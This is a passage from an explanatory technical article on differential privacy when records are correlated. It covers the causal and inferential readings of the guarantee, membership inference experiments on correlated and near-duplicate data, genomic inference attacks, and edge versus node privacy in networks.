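where the sum runs over every possible R, and Pr[R | z] is the probability that the rest of the data is R given that z is part of the dataset. If z′ is there instead, the probability of t is

Σ Pr[R | z′] × Pr[M(R + z′) = t]

The argument for the e^ε limit then goes as follows.

1. Choose one particular R. The datasets R + z and R + z′ are neighbours, so Pr[M(R + z′) = t] is at most e^ε times Pr[M(R + z) = t].
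2. If the records are independent, Ann's presence is no guide to who else is in the data, so Pr[R | z] and Pr[R | z′] both equal Pr[R]. Each term in one sum then has a partner in the other with the same weight, and no term is more than e^ε times its partner. The two sums must therefore be within a factor of e^ε of each other.
3. The attacker doesn't know which z′ took Ann's place and has to average over the candidates. An average of numbers that are all within the limit is within it too.

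The same steps work with z and z′ swapped, so the ratio lies between e^−ε and e^ε, and the limits on the odds and on the advantage follow.

Step 2 fails if the records are correlated, because the weights in the two sums are then different. A version of R that is common alongside Ann's record may be rare alongside somebody else's. Differential privacy limits only the probabilities that come from the mechanism's noise. The weights depend on how people got into the data, so adding noise doesn't change them.

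Humphries and colleagues consider the extreme case in which all n records are identical. The dataset is then either n copies of Ann's record or n copies of another record. Because these two datasets differ in every record, group privacy gives a limit of e^(nε). With 1,000 identical records and a very strict ε of 0.01, the limit is e^10, or about 22,000. A noisy count of the records that match Ann's reaches this limit.

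Most real correlations are weaker. Suppose Bob decides for himself, his nine relatives decide together, and their choice matches his with some known probability. The table gives the result for a stranger who starts at 50% and sees a figure of 12, again with ε = 0.5.

| Chance that the relatives chose as Bob did | How many times likelier the figure is if Bob took part | Stranger's belief that Bob took part |
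|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 1.65 | 62% |
| 75% | 4.8 | 83% |
| 90% | 13.5 | 93% |
| 99% | 78 | 98.7% |
| 100% | 148 | 99.3% |

In the 90% row, anyone who learned for certain that the relatives took part would put the odds that Bob took part at 9 to 1, without using Bob's own record. His record can multiply those odds by at most 1.65. So nearly all of what the stranger learns about Bob comes from his nine relatives' records.

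Correlation can also link people who have never met. Humphries and colleagues describe a city with several hospitals, one of which trains a model on its own patients. The attacker has Ann's record and knows roughly what each hospital's patients are like, but not which hospital trained the model. Without the model, the attacker can only guess whether Ann's record was used. The model may reveal which hospital trained it, because thousands of that hospital's records influence it in similar ways. If Ann's record looks typical of that hospital, it is more likely to have been used. Differentially private training hides what each patient contributed, but it is not designed to hide what the patients have in common.

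Humphries and colleagues say that none of this is a flaw in differential privacy. The training algorithm satisfies the definition in every case, but what counts as a successful attack has changed.

### Whether the definition assumes independence

Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal (2016) write in *Dependence Makes You Vulnerable* that differentially private mechanisms make a hidden assumption that the records in a database are independent. They illustrate this with a database of two numbers between 0 and 1, where the second is half the first plus half a random number. The data holder publishes the sum with noise added. If the first number were 1 instead of 0, the sum would rise by 1 directly and by another 0.5 through the second number, so the limit is 1.5ε for an attacker who knows how the numbers are related. At ε = 0.5, such an attacker who begins at 50% can reach 68%, compared with 62% if the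 numbers were independent.

That August, Mittal announced the work in a Princeton blog post, *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*. Frank McSherry, who co-wrote the 2006 paper that introduced the definition, objected in the comments. He wrote that the claim about independence was false, because the definition doesn't depend on how the data came about and its guarantee therefore holds for correlated records too. He added that nobody could check an assumption of independence anyway. In his view, Liu and colleagues wanted a different and stronger guarantee, one that keeps something secret even when withholding one's own data would not. Differential privacy guarantees only that no harm will come from taking part.

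Mittal replied that the work was about situations where withholding data isn't enough, and that these are the main case in social, communication and genetic data. Removing one person's genome from a database may do little for that person if a close relative's genome remains. He also complained that engineers apply differential privacy to such data as a black box, without asking which kind of secret they need to protect. McSherry accepted the point about relatives, but he doubted that anyone has the right to suppress a relative's contribution and thought that a person's genome is not really that person's secret.

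By this point they disagreed about very little of the mathematics. Mittal endorsed a distinction that McSherry had drawn in a post between "your secrets" and "secrets about you". Differential privacy protects secrets that people hold and could choose not to hand over. It doesn't promise to protect facts about them that others can find elsewhere.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala started this line of criticism, writing in 2012 that "Assumptionless privacy definitions are a myth". According to Tschantz and colleagues, the pair published a more qualified version in 2014. They now claimed that when records are correlated, some differentially private algorithms leak more than Kifer and Machanavajjhala's own inference-based standard allows. This claim is true, and McSherry's objection does not apply to it.

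*Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025) describes a belief, still widespread, that differential privacy strongly protects individuals whatever the distribution of the data, and gives a numerical counterexample with correlated entries.

### Observing a record and changing it

Tschantz and colleagues trace the dispute to two meanings of the phrase "if Ann's record were different". On the inferential reading, the phrase refers to what someone would conclude after learning what Ann's record says. The limit on an output t would then be

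Pr[t | Ann's record is d] ≤ e^ε × Pr[t | Ann's record is d′]

On the causal reading, it refers to what would happen if someone overwrote Ann's record and left everything else alone. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, "do" marks a value that somebody has set by intervening:

Pr[t | do(Ann's record := d)] ≤ e^ε × Pr[t | do(Ann's record := d′)]

Every ε-differentially private mechanism satisfies the causal inequality, however the records are correlated. In step 2 of the proof above, overwriting Ann's record doesn't change anyone else's, so the other records have the same probabilities on both sides and the weights match. In the inferential inequality, the weights match only if Ann's record gives no information about the others.

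Their main example is a mother and son, Ada and Byron, who both answer a survey about a genetic disease. Under ε-differential privacy, overwriting either answer changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. Changing Ada's genes before Byron was born could have changed both answers, so the limit on that effect is e^(2ε). Changing Byron's genes would change only his own answer, so the limit is e^ε. But each answer is evidence about the other person's genes too, so an attacker who wants to know about either of them can use both answers, and the limit on the attacker's inference is e^(2ε) in both cases. An ε on its own therefore limits the effect of one person's answer on the output, which may be much smaller than the evidence the output gives about that person.

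According to Tschantz and colleagues, both sides accept that differential privacy is equivalent to the inferential limit for an attacker who knows every other record. They also agree that if the records are independent, it is equivalent to the limit for attackers who know less, and that a limit that holds for less informed attackers under any correlations is strictly stronger than differential privacy. In *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016) likewise find that differential privacy protects against inference when people's data are independent, but that the protection can be much worse when the data are correlated.

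The causal reading can also be stated in terms of beliefs. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) compares what an attacker believes after seeing the output with what the attacker would have believed if the mechanism had run without one person's data. It does not compare the attacker's beliefs before and after the output. Under ε-differential privacy, the two probabilities for any statement about the data differ by at most e^ε − 1 (about 0.11 at ε = 0.1), whatever the attacker knew beforehand.

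In the infected household, suppose Bob refuses the test, the agency counts only his nine relatives, and everyone knows this. The true count is now 9 or 0, and the agency is about 90 (e^4.5) times as likely to publish 12 if the count is 9 as if it is 0. Someone who initially gave a 50% chance that Bob was ill becomes 98.9% sure after seeing 12, compared with 99.3% if he takes the test. Refusing therefore lowers that person's certainty by less than half a percentage point.

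The blog post *Differential Privacy and Publicly Known Constraints* extends this argument with the example of a company that has 10 people at salary level 1, including Alice. Years ago, the company published exactly how many more people each level had than level 1. Now it publishes a noisy count for every level. Subtracting the known difference from each count gives another estimate of the number at level 1, and averaging these estimates removes most of the noise. With 100 levels and ε = 0.5, rounding the average gives exactly 10 about 92% of the time. Anyone who knows the other nine people at level 1 can then work out that Alice is the tenth.

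If the company leaves Alice out of the new counts, only one of the 100 estimates changes, and the average falls by 0.01. The attack works almost as well, so Alice's record did not expose her. This supports the causal reading, but the old and new releases together still exposed her, and she could not have prevented this by withholding her data.

### Why the definition has to cover unlikely datasets

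The causal reading is safe only if it covers every possible dataset, including those that would never occur. Desfontaines shows this in *Lowering the cost of anonymization* with an example from Adam Smith. Suppose every record in a database appears three times. If a mechanism finds a value that appears once next to a value that appears twice, it treats the single value as altered and restores it. It then publishes the whole database.

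Overwriting Ann's record doesn't change what this mechanism publishes, because the two remaining copies reveal the original value. On data where every record appears three times, the mechanism passes the causal test with ε = 0 while exposing everybody. It fails the definition of differential privacy, which also covers databases without triplicates, where changing one record does change the output. Desfontaines concludes that switching to a causal definition doesn't solve every problem with correlations when researchers relax differential privacy to cover only attackers with partial knowledge. This matters in practice because such relaxations need less noise, which often makes them attractive.

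### A study that links smoking to cancer

Medical research is the standard test of the two readings. Suppose an insurer thinks that smokers are no likelier than anyone else to get lung cancer and puts the risk at 1%. A study then follows 10,000 smokers and publishes the number who develop the disease, with noise at ε = 0.5. The figure is 1,503, so the insurer raises its estimate for every smoker to 15%. Ann smokes, and the insurer knows it, but she was never in the study. (The numbers are invented.)

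On the inferential reading, the study badly violated Ann's privacy. The insurer's estimate of the odds that she will get lung cancer rose from 1/99 to about 15/85, a factor of 17, although the limit is e^0.5, or about 1.65. On the causal reading, the study did not violate her privacy, because nothing that happened to her depends on her data. If she had taken part, the count would have changed by at most 1, and the insurer would still have raised her premium. Kasiviswanathan and Smith use a similar case to argue, as Dwork does with the example of Terry Gross's height, that no useful release can meet the inferential standard.

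The limit on membership inference still holds here if people joined the study independently of one another. The insurer can learn from the figure of 1,503 that smokers are at risk, but gets almost no evidence about whether any particular smoker took part. The correlation between smoking and cancer changes what people can infer about Ann's health. The limit on membership inference weakens only when a correlation involves who is in the data, as with the household rule or the choice of hospital.

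Many researchers therefore reject the inferential reading as a general standard. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* objects that comparing beliefs before and after a release treats any general discovery as a privacy violation. In 2021, ten specialists made the same argument in a dispute about the US census. Kenny and others had used census data to predict people's ethnicity from their surnames and addresses, and tested the predictions on about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. They found that predictions from the differentially private data were as accurate as those from the older data, and concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

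Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, replied that calling these predictions a privacy violation was like blaming cancer research for revealing that a smoker is at risk. The predictions rely on how names and places relate to ethnicity across the population. A person who moves to another part of the country can get a different prediction, although their ethnicity has not changed. In their view, Kenny and others had shown that the private data were still good for research.

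This answer works well for smoking and surnames but less well for Bob. The link between smoking and cancer applies to millions of people, and finding it was the purpose of the study. A noisy count for one address reveals a fact about ten particular people, and keeping that fact hidden would not harm medical research. The causal reading treats the two cases alike because in both the output would be much the same without the person's record.

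*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* explains that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell how much of an attacker's change in belief comes from facts about the population and how much from the individual's own data. One solution is to consider only the strong adversary. Another is to assume that records are independent, but the paper notes that this may be unreasonable for data such as the health of people exposed to a contagious disease.

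A smaller ε can sometimes limit what a stranger learns about a household while keeping the study's result useful. At ε = 0.05, the noise has a standard deviation of 28. The study's count of about 1,500 would still put smokers' risk at 15%, plus or minus 0.3 points. For the household of ten, the factor falls from e^5 to e^0.5, so a stranger who sees a figure of 12 can again be at most 62% sure. This works because the household is small and the number of smokers is large. It doesn't help in the hospital example, where the correlated group is everyone in the data.

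### Secrets that one person cannot keep

The causal reading better describes what the definition guarantees. It requires no assumption that the data holder can't check, and it answers Ann's question when researchers ask for her data, which is whether sharing it will make things worse for her. This was Dwork's original promise, that if a harmful disclosure happens, "it will not be the presence of her data that causes it".

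McSherry went further and questioned whether a right to prevent inferences is privacy at all. As Tschantz and colleagues summarise his argument, such a right would stop people from using data and making scientific progress, so perhaps people should expect privacy only for data they own. He challenged the critics to justify the broader claim to privacy. As of 2020, Tschantz and colleagues knew of no explicit response.

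For membership inference, though, the critics have a strong case. The attacker wants to know whether Ann's record was used, and evidence from any record will serve. Humphries and colleagues object to the thought experiment behind the strong adversary, in which a coin toss decides whether a record goes into the training data before the model is trained. A real data holder trains the model once, and the attacker then asks about a record whose membership is already settled. Nobody assigned people to the dataset at random, so whatever brought Ann into it probably brought in other people like her. A hospital cannot guarantee patients that ε = 0.5 keeps every membership guess below 62% unless it also knows how those patients came to be in its data.

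Tschantz and colleagues consider the causal reading relevant to a person deciding whether to take part, and the inferential reading relevant to the participants as a group. They give the example of a neural network that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. If its developers had trained it with differential privacy, each participant could be sure of having had little influence on it. But anyone could still use it on a photograph of a person who had refused to take part. People who feared this would have to persuade others to stay out of the study too, because staying out themselves would not protect them.

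## Attacks measured on correlated data

Correlated records can give an attacker more evidence than ε seems to allow. In experiments first posted in 2020 and revised in 2023, Humphries and colleagues measured how much this helps ordinary attackers. They trained small neural networks with differential privacy, drawing the members from one group of people and the non-members from another, then ran standard attacks that had no information about the groups.

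The experiments used six public datasets. Adult and Census both come from US census records of the mid-1990s, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Compas holds records of criminal defendants, and the model predicts who will reoffend. The others cover Texas hospital stays, heart patients at four hospitals, and students at two Portuguese schools. Each model was a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The researchers set δ to 0.00001, varied ε from 0.01 to 100, and also trained networks without differential privacy.

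The researchers ran two versions of the loss-threshold attack of Yeom and colleagues, one with the average training loss as its threshold and one with the best possible threshold. Where they had enough data, they also ran the shadow-model attack. For comparison, they pooled the members and non-members, drew new member and non-member sets at random, and retrained the models.

| Members | Non-members | Advantage, compared with the shuffled data |
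|---|---|---|
| One of two clusters of similar people in Adult or Compas | The other cluster | Far higher, and close to 1 in some cases |
| People in Adult, with one sex or education level over-represented | An even mix | From negative to above the limit for independent records |
| Heart patients at one hospital | Patients at the other three | Much higher |
| Students at one school | Students at the other | Higher |
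| Hospital stays in Texas health region 3 | Stays in other regions | Somewhat higher |
| Records in Census | Records in Adult | Considerably higher |

The clusters gave the most extreme results. On Adult, the advantage was close to 1 whenever ε was 1 or more, although the limit for independent records at ε = 1 is 0.46. On Compas, it reached about 1 at ε = 10, where the limit is already 0.9999, so the attacker gained nearly all the advantage that this weak guarantee allows. Humphries and colleagues created the clusters artificially, with an algorithm that groups similar records, and they acknowledge that real data may not contain such strong dependence.

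The other splits are more realistic. The Texas split, which resembles how a regional health authority might train a model on its own hospitals' records, had a smaller effect than the rest. Census and Adult come from the same source, but different researchers extracted them using different rules. This difference raised the attacker's advantage considerably, and private training did little to reduce it.

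### When one group is easier to predict

On the Adult data, a network trained only on women at ε = 0.01 leaked about as much as an unprotected network trained on equal numbers of men and women. If the records had been independent, private training would have limited the attack's advantage to about 0.005, making the attack useless.

When at least three-quarters of the members were men, however, the advantage could be negative, meaning that the attack labelled non-members as members more often than it did members. Humphries and colleagues explain that women's incomes were easier to predict than men's, even for a network trained only on men. The attack treats a small error as a sign of membership, but the network made smaller errors on the non-members, half of whom were women, than on the mostly male members.

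The same explanation probably accounts for much of the positive advantage in the women-only network. Suppose that 10% of women and 20% of men earn more than $50,000, and that a "model" ignores its training data and always predicts a lower income. It is right for 90% of women and 80% of men. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the model is right gets these results:

- If the members are all women, the true positive rate is 0.90 and the false positive rate is 0.85, so the advantage is 0.05.
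- If the members are all men, the true positive rate is 0.80 and the false positive rate is still 0.85, so the advantage is −0.05.

This model satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0, so it reveals nothing about anyone's data. The attack's advantage comes entirely from how the experimenter chose the two groups.

If a model reveals which group it was trained on, the attack should still work when the groups are swapped. It did for the clusters, with very similar results. In the heart data, each of the four hospitals served in turn as the training set, and the attack's advantage was generally above the shuffled level. These results are better evidence of a leak than those from the women-only network.

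The experiment with men and women also shows how a developer could miss the problem. The networks were about as accurate on the training data as on 2,500 new people with the same ratio of men to women, especially at low ε. A developer who had data only from similar people would conclude that the model generalizes well and that a membership attack would fail.

### Detecting a person or a population

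The similar accuracy on new people also suggests that the attacks were not detecting individuals. Van Dartel, Damie and Hahn (2025) tested this directly on the heart data in *Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in heterogeneous-data setups*, with a different attack and without differentially private training. The attacker tuned the attack on records from one hospital, and the model's training data came from another. They then varied where the non-members came from.

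| Share of non-members from a source other than the members' hospital | Accuracy of the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 47.8% |
| 25% | 60.7% |
| 50% | 57.8% |
| 75% | 70.2% |
| All | 91.2% |

The attack did no better than random guessing, which would give 50%, when it had to distinguish the hospital's patients whose records went into the model from those whose records did not. It succeeded when it only had to recognise the hospital's patients. Accuracy dips in the middle of the table, perhaps because the datasets are small, but the difference between the two ends is large. Van Dartel and colleagues suggest calling what Humphries and colleagues measured "distribution membership" inference.

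Membership inference benchmarks for large models have a related problem. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed that "blind" attacks, which never query the model, beat the best published attacks on eight benchmarks. On a benchmark of Wikipedia pages, a classifier based only on which words a page contained found 94.7% of members at a 5% false positive rate, while the best attack that used a model found 43.2%.

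Carefully matching members and non-members doesn't always solve this. One benchmark used research papers from February 2023 as members and papers from March 2023 as non-members. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain the term "GPT-4" or a label from one conference's submission files, because OpenAI released GPT-4 and the conference had its deadline that month. Das and colleagues conclude that scores on such benchmarks give no information about what a model leaks.

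This objection applies only partly to Humphries and colleagues. A blind attack works only if the attacker knows what members look like. In their example of a city with several hospitals, the attacker doesn't know this, so any success must come from the model. The same reasoning applies to the experiments with clusters, where the attack worked whichever cluster the members came from. But in the experiments where one group was always the members, an attacker who knew this could have done well without a model.

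Humphries and colleagues defend their choice of non-members by arguing that real datasets are often collected this way, as when a hospital trains a model on its own patients. By this argument, the usual experiment is artificial because it splits one dataset at random into members and non-members. Van Dartel and colleagues accept that defences are necessary when non-members come from a different source than members.

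How much this matters to Ann depends on how many of the hospital's patients are in the data. Suppose a city has 100,000 patients, her hospital treats 10,000 of them, and the hospital trained a model on data from 1,000 of those. An attack identifies the hospital's patients perfectly but labels all of them as being in the data. Across the whole city, its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is about 9%, so its advantage is about 0.91. Among the hospital's own patients, both rates are 1 and the advantage is 0.

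A person picked at random from the city has a 1% chance of being a member, and the attack can raise the attacker's estimate to 10%. This multiplies the odds by 11, while ε = 1 would allow a factor of at most 2.7 if the records were independent. Accusing such a person of being a member would still be wrong nine times out of ten. If the hospital had trained on all 10,000 patients, every patient would be a member, so an attacker who recognised Ann as a patient could be certain about her.

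Attacks on correlated data are also unsuitable for auditing a training algorithm. *Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an attack's success gives a lower limit on ε when the records are sampled independently. An auditor who measured an advantage of 0.95 on clustered data and applied the usual formula would conclude that ε is at least 3.7, even if the algorithm satisfied ε = 1.

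### Near-duplicates in language models

Large language models train on many slightly different copies of the same text, such as a news agency's story that several newspapers have edited. This can lead an attacker to conclude wrongly that a model was trained on a particular text. Liu, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026), using 200 groups of similar news articles and 128 fine-tuned copies of Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

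LiRA's threshold was set to misclassify 1% of articles outside the training data as members when the data contained no similar article. When the data contained a near-duplicate of an article but not the article itself, LiRA classified the article as a member 99.7% of the time, compared with roughly 1–2% for articles without near-duplicates. With GPT-2 and Wikipedia text, near-duplicates raised this false-positive rate from 1.4% to 81%.

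Removing near-duplicates before training, as developers often do, did not prevent false accusations. Yiyong Liu and colleagues removed articles that shared at least 80% of their five-token sequences with another article, then retrained the model. With a threshold meant to give 5% false accusations, the attack still wrongly accused 92% of articles that were absent from the training data but had near-duplicates in it that were 50–70% similar. Similar wording mattered much more than similar meaning, as paraphrases with almost no wording in common raised the rate only to 10%.

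The models did retain some evidence about the exact text. When the training data always included near-duplicates of an article, the attack could still tell whether the exact article was there too, with an AUC of 0.75. It could much more easily tell whether the data included any near-duplicates, with an AUC of 0.98. For image classifiers, the AUC for the exact image was only 0.52, almost the same as guessing. So whether an attack detects a record or only something similar can depend on what the model is trained to do.

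Yiyong Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors refuse to say whether an exact record was in the training data when they can't rule out near-duplicates. This matters in copyright disputes, where a false accusation can harm the developer. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues more broadly that nobody can know an attack's real false positive rate without a proper sample of texts that could have been in the training data but were not.

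Their main experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, so they don't show how far private training would reduce the effect. Group privacy gives only a weak guarantee here, because the limit for a story with 20 near-duplicates is 20ε. Tests with exact copies suggest that the actual protection can be much better. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) planted records in fine-tuning data between 1 and 64 times and measured their perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text a high probability. After ordinary fine-tuning, perplexity was low for records with many copies, and first removing names and other identifiers from the data hardly helped. With DP-SGD, perplexity stayed higher even for these records.

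*PrivCode* (2025) reports a similar result for four language models that write code. With ε = 4, none of the models reproduced any of the planted personal details, no matter how often the details appeared in the training data. But an attacker may still be able to detect that a text was in the training data even if the model never reproduces it. Repeated secrets are also easier to define than the loose similarities between patients of one hospital.

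### Attackers who know who is connected

An attacker may also use the correlations deliberately. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) criticises earlier attacks for testing each record separately, and proposes one that uses the dependence between different records' membership. Earlier researchers had tried to exploit people's social and family ties, mainly to infer what their records contained.

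In the 2016 paper that started the argument with McSherry, Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal used data from Gowalla, a social network where people shared the places they visited. They chose 6,969 users around New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles, with 47,502 friendships between them. Friends tended to visit nearby places, so their records were correlated. The researchers described each user by their six most visited places, grouped the users into eight clusters and published the clusters' centres with Laplace noise added.

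The attacker tries to locate one user from the noisy centres and the locations of the other 6,968. Liu and colleagues divided each city into a grid of 400 squares and compared two ways of estimating how likely the user was to be in each square:

1. An attacker who ignores friendships counts how many other users are in the square.
2. An attacker who knows the friendship graph also gives more weight to squares near the user's friends.

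The paper measures the leak as the reduction in the attacker's uncertainty, which was 8.38 bits before the attack, equivalent to choosing among about 330 equally likely squares. According to the paper, the attacker with the friendship graph made smaller errors and learned more than the ε limit allows. Even with the locations of only 3,500 other users, this attacker learned more than one who knew all 6,968 locations but ignored friendships.

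The result is weaker evidence against differential privacy than it appears. The attacker who knows the other 6,968 locations is the strong adversary, for whom the ε limit holds despite the correlations, so the leakage above that limit must come from the friendship graph. The starting figure of 8.38 bits is the uncertainty of an attacker who ignores the graph, so the measure counts information from the graph as part of the leak.

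McSherry asked why the leak should be zero when ε is zero and the output therefore carries no information. Liu replied on the Princeton blog that it is zero for an attacker who ignores friendships, but not for one who uses them. The experiment shows convincingly that friends' locations help to locate a person, but not how much the published centres added. The centres could in principle add more than ε allows for an attacker who knows only half of the other users, but Liu and colleagues did not measure their contribution separately.

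### Relatives' genomes

Genetic data have a more exact form of dependence, because the laws of inheritance determine which combinations of genes a family can have. *Differential privacy under dependent tuples* (2020) used this dependence to attack simple counts of genetic variants. A follow-up by Almadhoun, Ayday and Ulusoy (2020), *Inference attacks against differentially private query results from genomic datasets*, extended the attack to the statistics that disease studies publish.

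Suppose a noisy count covers a father, a mother and their son, and the attacker works out that they have three copies of a variant in total. Each person has zero, one or two copies. Without knowing that they are related, the attacker would have to consider seven combinations, and the son could have any number of copies from zero to two. But a parent with two copies always passes one on, and a parent with none never does. Knowing the relationship therefore leaves only three combinations, and the son has exactly one copy in all of them.

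At a large ε, the noise does little to hide the total. One person can add two to the total, so at ε = 5 the Laplace noise has a scale of 0.4, and rounding the noisy total gives the exact one 71% of the time. At ε = 0.1, it does so only 2.5% of the time.

Almadhoun and colleagues tested the attack on the genome of Manuel Corpas, a biologist who had published his own DNA data and that of his parents, sister and aunt. They combined the family with people from a public collection of genomes and tried to infer 100 of Corpas's variants from differentially private statistics. An attacker who used the family relationships inferred up to 50% more variants from variant frequencies than one who ignored the relationships, and up to 40% more from chi-square statistics, which measure how strongly a variant is linked to a disease.

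These gains depended on statistics about very small groups. The attack on variant frequencies worked best when the frequencies covered only Corpas and his parents, and including more unrelated people made it much less accurate. Beyond 20 unrelated people, the size of the group was itself a protection. A published average over thousands of participants would reveal far less to this attacker. The study tested only one person from one family.

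Almadhoun and colleagues then used the inferred genome for a membership attack on another dataset, of 40 people with a sensitive trait and 40 without it. They asked for the frequencies of up to 250 variants among the people with the trait, and set the false positive rate at 10%. With Corpas's real genome and exact frequencies, the attack detected him more than 80% of the time after 190 queries about randomly chosen variants. With a genome inferred from statistics at ε = 5 and noisy frequencies, also at ε = 5, it reached 80% after 170 queries, although some of the inferred variants were wrong. With a genome inferred from statistics at an ε below 2, the detection rate stayed at 70% or less.

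A detection rate of 80% at this false positive rate is within the limit for ε = 5, which is over 99%. The correlation helped indirectly, because an attacker normally needs a person's record before testing for membership, and here the relatives' data supplied most of it.

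## Network data

Relatives' genomes are correlated through inheritance, but each genome is one person's record, whereas a record in network data describes a connection between people. A network, or graph, consists of nodes, which here represent people, and edges, which represent connections between them, such as friendships, phone calls or sexual partnerships.

It is hard to say whose data an edge is. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email in which Alice hopes that Bob is recovering well from surgery. Alice wrote the email, but it reveals private information about Bob. If the data holder attributes each email only to its sender, a guarantee for everything Bob contributed won't cover this email.

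Edges also lead to other edges, because people meet through friends, reply to those who write to them, and mix with people like themselves. One friendship is therefore evidence about others, so almost no real network has the independence that the limits on guessing require.

### What neighbouring networks differ in

Under edge differential privacy (edge DP), neighbouring networks differ in one connection. The version that Michael Hay and others proposed in 2009 also lets them differ by one person with no connections, but many later versions keep the set of people fixed. Hehir, Niu and Slavković (2025) note in *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy* that the difference matters if being in the network is sensitive. With a fixed set of people, an algorithm could publish the name of everyone in a network of HIV patients and still satisfy edge DP with ε = 0.

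Edge DP doesn't protect facts about each person, such as age or diagnosis, either. *PriDyG* (2026), a system that answers questions about changing networks, includes a language model that reads the text attached to each node. The model uses none of the privacy budget because edge DP doesn't cover that text.

Under node differential privacy (node DP), neighbouring networks differ in one person, all of that person's connections and any data attached to them. This matches Ann's choice to take part or stay out, so Hehir and colleagues think node DP suits the causal reading better than edge DP. By contrast, nobody decides for both people whether to report a friendship. Some versions of node DP keep the number of people fixed and let one person's connections change in any way.

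Ganesh and colleagues introduced fixed-graph DP as a compromise. Neighbouring networks have the same people and connections, but the data attached to one person's connections may differ. For a collection of emails, a trained model would be nearly the same if somebody rewrote every email Bob sent or received. This protects information about Bob's surgery in those emails, whether he or his friends mentioned it. It does not protect the record of who wrote to whom, which an algorithm could publish in full with ε = 0.

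### Counting connections among 1,000 people

Suppose a data holder wants to publish the number of connections among 1,000 people. Adding or removing one connection changes the count by 1, so edge DP needs Laplace noise with a scale of 1/ε. One person could be connected to all 999 others, so node DP needs a scale of 999/ε. If nobody could have more than 10 connections, removing a person would change the count by at most 10, and a scale of 10/ε would be enough for node DP.

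The table gives the result for ε = 0.5 if people have six connections on average, which makes 3,000 connections in all.

| Guarantee | Most the count can change | Noise scale | Standard deviation of the noise | Share of the true count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-graph DP | 0 | none | 0 | 0% |
| Edge DP | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 0.1% |
| Node DP, at most ten connections each | 10 | 20 | 28 | 0.9% |
| Node DP, no limit on connections | 999 | 1,998 | 2,826 | 94% |

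Under node differential privacy, a count of connections is useless unless the number of connections per person is limited. The noise must be large enough to hide a person connected to everyone, although such a person probably doesn't exist because most real networks are sparse.

Edge DP gives an accurate count but much weaker protection for people. If Ann has 50 connections, ε = 0.5 limits the evidence about any one of them to 0.5, but group privacy limits the evidence about all 50 together only to 50ε = 25. This allows a likelihood ratio of up to e^25, or about 72 billion. An attacker who knows every other connection in the network could then test whether the data include Ann's 50 connections or she has none. The two possible counts differ by 50 and the noise has a scale of 2, so choosing the one closer to the noisy count is wrong only about twice in a million times.

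The data holder could lower the ε of each connection until Ann's total was acceptable, but protecting a person with 999 connections at a total ε of 0.5 requires a noise scale of 1,998, the same as node DP needs.

### Why trimming breaks node DP

A limit of ten connections per person would solve the problem if the data holder could rely on it, but node DP has to hold for every possible network, including one in which somebody has 999 connections. Trimming the network until nobody has more than ten connections and then adding noise with a scale of 10/ε doesn't work, because one person can change how everybody else's connections are trimmed.

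Suppose the data holder drops everyone who has more than ten connections. Without Ann, the network has 999 people with exactly ten connections each, which makes 4,995 connections. Ann then joins and connects to all of them. Everyone now has at least 11 connections, so the data holder drops everyone. One person has changed the count from 4,995 to 0, and noise with a scale of 20 can't hide that change.

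A gentler method goes through the connections in order and keeps each one unless either person has already reached the limit. *Node Differential Privacy via Node-Stable Graph Projections* (Aden-Ali, Sealfon and colleagues, 2026) shows how this fails on a chain. Suppose 1,000 people stand in a line, each connected to the next, and the limit is one connection each. Going from left to right, the method keeps 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and so on, up to 999–1000. Then Zoe joins at the left end and connects to person 1. The method now keeps Zoe–1, 2–3, 4–5 and so on, and drops every connection it kept before.

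The number of kept connections is 500 with or without Zoe, so adding her doesn't change a simple count, but it can greatly change a total of what the connections contain. If the messages between 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on mention an illness and the others don't, the number of kept messages that mention it falls from 500 to 0 when Zoe is added. With a limit of one connection and ε = 0.5, the noise would have a scale of 2, which is too small to hide that change. The same can happen with a limit of ten if everyone in the line has nine other connections that come earlier in the order.

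### Trimming that one person cannot upset

Researchers have worked on this problem since at least 2013, when Kasiviswanathan and others proposed a method they called projection in *Analyzing Graphs with Node-level Differential Privacy*. It maps a network onto one in which each person has a limited number of connections. A good projection leaves a network unchanged if nobody exceeds the limit, and its output changes little when one person joins or leaves, even if some people exceed the limit.

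For totals, Aden-Ali and colleagues found a simple method. Each connection carries a value between 0 and 1, and the algorithm considers connections in order from the largest value to the smallest. It keeps each one unless either person has already reached the limit D. A newcomer can still set off a long series of replacements. But each replacement involves a value no larger than the one before, so for each of the newcomer's connections that the algorithm keeps, the total changes by

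w₁ − w₂ + w₃ − w₄ + …

where w₁ is the value of the newcomer's connection and each later value is no larger than the last. Each subtraction cancels at least as much as the next addition puts back, so the sum lies between 0 and w₁, which is at most 1. The algorithm keeps at most D of the newcomer's connections, so the total can change by at most D. In the line of 1,000 people, the algorithm would consider the messages that mention the illness first, and the total would stay at 500.

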